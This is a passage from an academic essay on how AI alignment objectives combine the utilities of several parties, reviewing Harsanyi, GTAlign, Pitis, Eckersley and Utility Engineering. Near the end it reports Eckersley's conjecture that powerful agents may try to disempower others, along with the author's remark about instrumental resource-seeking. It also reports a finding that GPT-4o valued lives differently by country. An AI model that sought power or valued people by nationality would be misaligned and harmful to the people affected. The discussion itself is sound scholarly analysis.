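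Adding these utilities also determines how much weight each person gets. If Ann and Bob benefit equally from an option but Ann chooses it more consistently, the model gives her a larger utility for it. In the example, the value of −9 means the second type of user almost never chooses option 1. They may have a lot to lose or just find the comparison easy. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it can't support the assumption that everyone's errors have the same size.

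### The square root of two parties' welfare

In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine utilities differently, training a language model to maximise √(*UL*), where *U* is the user's welfare and *L* is the model's. They chose this formula because it is zero if either side gets nothing and gives more weight to gains for whichever side has less.

Consider a choice between a certain result and a coin toss.

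| | *U* | *L* | √(*UL*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain result | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Toss, heads | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Toss, tails | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The toss has an expected score of 2, so a system that maximises the expected score will choose the certain result. But the toss gives each party an expected value of 2.5. If *U* and *L* are expectational utilities that represent what is better for each party, the toss is better for both, and the system's ranking violates the principle of personal good.

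We could try to avoid this conflict by reading the numbers as levels of wellbeing and treating risk to wellbeing as bad. If each party's utility is the logarithm of its level, an even chance of 4 or 1 is only as good as 2 for certain, so the certain 2.2 is better for both. But this creates another conflict. Let *L* be 1 for certain, and let the user have either 2.2 for certain or an even chance of 4 or 1. The system compares √2.2, which is about 1.48, with an expected 1.5, and chooses the gamble. On the logarithmic reading, the gamble is worse for the user and makes no difference to the model.

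No reading works if each party's ranking is complete. When *L* is fixed, the system ranks the user's prospects by the expected value of √*U*, so by the principle of personal good, a prospect with a higher expected value of √*U* must be better for the user. The same applies to *L*. The toss in the table is then better for both parties, since 1.5 is more than 1.48, but the system ranks it lower.

The problem comes from averaging the square root of the product. If we average the logarithm of the product instead, we keep the same ranking of risk-free outcomes in which both parties have positive scores, and we get a sum with one term for each party. This sum can satisfy the principle if the logarithm of each party's score represents what is better for that party. Pitis points out more generally that when a formula for combining individual values is not linear, the individual and combined values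 can't all be expectational utilities.

The formula also needs a natural zero. If we add 10 to every number in the table, the certain result scores 12.2 and each result of the toss scores about 12.4, so the order reverses.

Zhu and colleagues build *U* and *L* from scores rather than deriving them from gambles. Answer quality makes up half of *U*, and the rest rewards suitable length and short reasoning. *L* combines scores for answer quality, length, following the required format, and a table of payoffs that the model writes before it answers. A lower *L* may therefore not be bad for anyone. The principle of personal good applies only if we take *L* to represent someone's good, such as the good of the company that runs the model.

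The model's training instructions also use a different rule, which is to choose the action with the highest *sum* of the two payoffs. This rule would favour (4, 1) over (2.2, 2.2). The instructions allow negative payoffs too, although the product of two negative numbers is positive, so (−4, −4) would score 4.

The trained model's average √(*UL*) was 7.2% higher than that of the comparison methods, and three human raters gave it 4.15 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 3.46 for the original model. But these results do not show that the product is a better measure of overall good than the sum, because the product may just be easier to train on. On all four sets of tasks, the model trained on the product also achieved a higher sum than the model trained on the sum (1.03 compared with 0.92 on maths problems).

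### Objectives that discount the future differently

Pitis shows that adding objectives can also go wrong when they place different weights on the future. In his example, an agent chooses between work and play each day. Play is worth 0.5 on the day and loses half its value with each day of delay. Work is worth 0.3 and loses only 10% of its value per day. The agent adds the two values.

| Plan | Value today |
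|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

To rule this out, Pitis also requires "dynamic consistency", meaning that today's ranking of tomorrow's options should match tomorrow's ranking. He proves that if the objectives can have different discount rates and the combined reward depends only on the current situation and action, a combined ranking cannot in general satisfy both this requirement and Harsanyi's premises. The combined ranking would need a single discount rate, but it would have to use play's rate when two plans are equally good for work but not for play, and work's rate in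 the opposite case.

He solves this by letting the reward depend on the past. After the first day, the agent keeps counting play at 0.5 and work at 0.9 of their original weights. Starting work on the second day is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and playing for another day before starting work is worth 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. The drawback is that the objective with the higher discount rate counts for less and less. If the objectives belong to two people, such as a couple who share a household robot, the more impatient one will eventually have almost no influence.

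Pitis notes that the problem would disappear if there were an "objective" time preference for everyone. A function that represents betterness might have one. If wellbeing matters equally whenever it occurs, Ann's impatience may affect what she prefers, but it does not make her later years count for less.

### Alignment as social choice

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) look for a simpler way to combine people's utilities. They assume each person's utility is a weighted sum of measurable features of a decision. A system's "impact" is how much of each feature its decisions deliver on average, compared with choosing at random.

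For instance, a system might deliver 0.3 more speed and 0.1 less privacy than random choice. If Ann's weights for speed and privacy are 2 and 1, she gains 0.5. If Bob's are 1 and 4, he loses 0.1, so the total gain is 0.4. Since everyone's gain is a weighted sum of the same few numbers, finding the system with the highest total is a standard problem of maximising a linear function. The designers can also add limits, such as a minimum gain for each person or group.

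These limits apply to averages over many decisions. Someone could do very badly in one decision and still stay above the minimum because of small gains in the others. A designer who cares about the final distribution would need a different limit.

Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify weighted sums, and they also use the Bradley–Terry model, so the question about scale applies here too. The problem is more serious if people report their own utilities, because Ann could multiply her weights by ten to gain influence over the total. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore study methods under which nobody can gain by misreporting. One is to hold a separate vote on each decision, counting only which option each person prefers. Another is to follow the preferences of a person picked at random. Neither method uses the strength of anyone's preferences, so neither always maximises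 the total.

The paper's data include people's preferences about kidney allocation and trolley problems. Most people who answer such questions won't be affected by the result, so their answers are better read as moral judgements than as reports of what would be good for them. Harsanyi's premises, read as claims about betterness, don't imply that we should add up moral judgements. If a million people believe that a patient's race should affect her place in the queue for a kidney, their number is no reason to think that this would make the outcome better.

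### Should the objective be incomplete?

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a complete ranking at all. His argument starts from theorems in population ethics by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of them uses four conditions:

- Some population of people with very good lives is at least as good as any population, however large, of people with lives barely worth living.
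- Making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living does not make things worse.
- For any unequal population with a well-off group and a large enough badly off group, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same level, somewhere between the two.
- If two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one with the higher level is better.

The argument starts with the excellent population in the first condition. The second condition lets us raise its members' wellbeing slightly and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. The third lets us then give everyone the same level of wellbeing, just above that of the added people. The result is at least as good as the original population. The fourth implies that a population with a slightly higher level, still barely worth living, is better than the original, which contradicts the first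 condition.

Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to make a system reject one of these conditions while people disagree so much about which is false. Letting the system learn from human choices would not help if it still ends up with a complete ranking.

The first of two alternatives he considers is to leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that at least two of the conditions must then remain unsettled. If only one were unsettled, the others would determine its answer by transitivity, and that answer would be wrong.

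The second is to give each complete ranking a probability. If *n* conditions form a cycle, every ranking violates at least one of them. The probabilities of violating each condition therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of those probabilities is 1/*n* or more. With the four conditions above, the system must assign at least one condition a 25% or greater probability of being false.

Deciding what the system should do is then harder. If the system gives equal probability to three rankings, "probably better" can form the same cycle as "brighter on most nights" did for the planets, and a system that always switched to the probably better option would keep switching forever. One of Eckersley's suggestions is that the system act only if one option is more likely than any other to be the best, by some margin, and otherwise ask people. This works when people have time to answer, but they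 will face the same conflict between the conditions.

Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents will almost always try to disempower others if their objectives are open-ended and involve no uncertainty, while agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. The second claim is doubtful, because money, computing power and freedom from interference would help an agent pursue almost any objective it considers possible.

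### Do language models' value judgements satisfy the axioms?

A language model may already have something like a utility function, even if nobody wrote one for it. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two described outcomes they preferred, then fitted utilities to the answers, assuming normally distributed errors. Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest ones, the probability of a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) was below 1%.

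They also presented lotteries as options and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the expected utility of its outcomes. The two were closer in larger models. Ordinary reward models lack this kind of evidence, which tests whether a scale based on errors also predicts choices between gambles. But a good match on average could hide systematic violations of independence, and finding them would require pairs of choices like Allais's.

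The design provides less evidence about completeness, because a model that must choose A or B cannot answer that neither is better. Its choices can look complete even if it has no view. Answers may also depend on how a question is presented. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), found that language models' answers to survey questions about cultural values were unstable across formats.

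If a model's choices were perfectly consistent, we could conclude only that some utility function represents them. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied a higher value for lives in some countries than in others. A ranking like this can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory, but a system that followed it would choose the worse outcome whenever nationality changed its choice.
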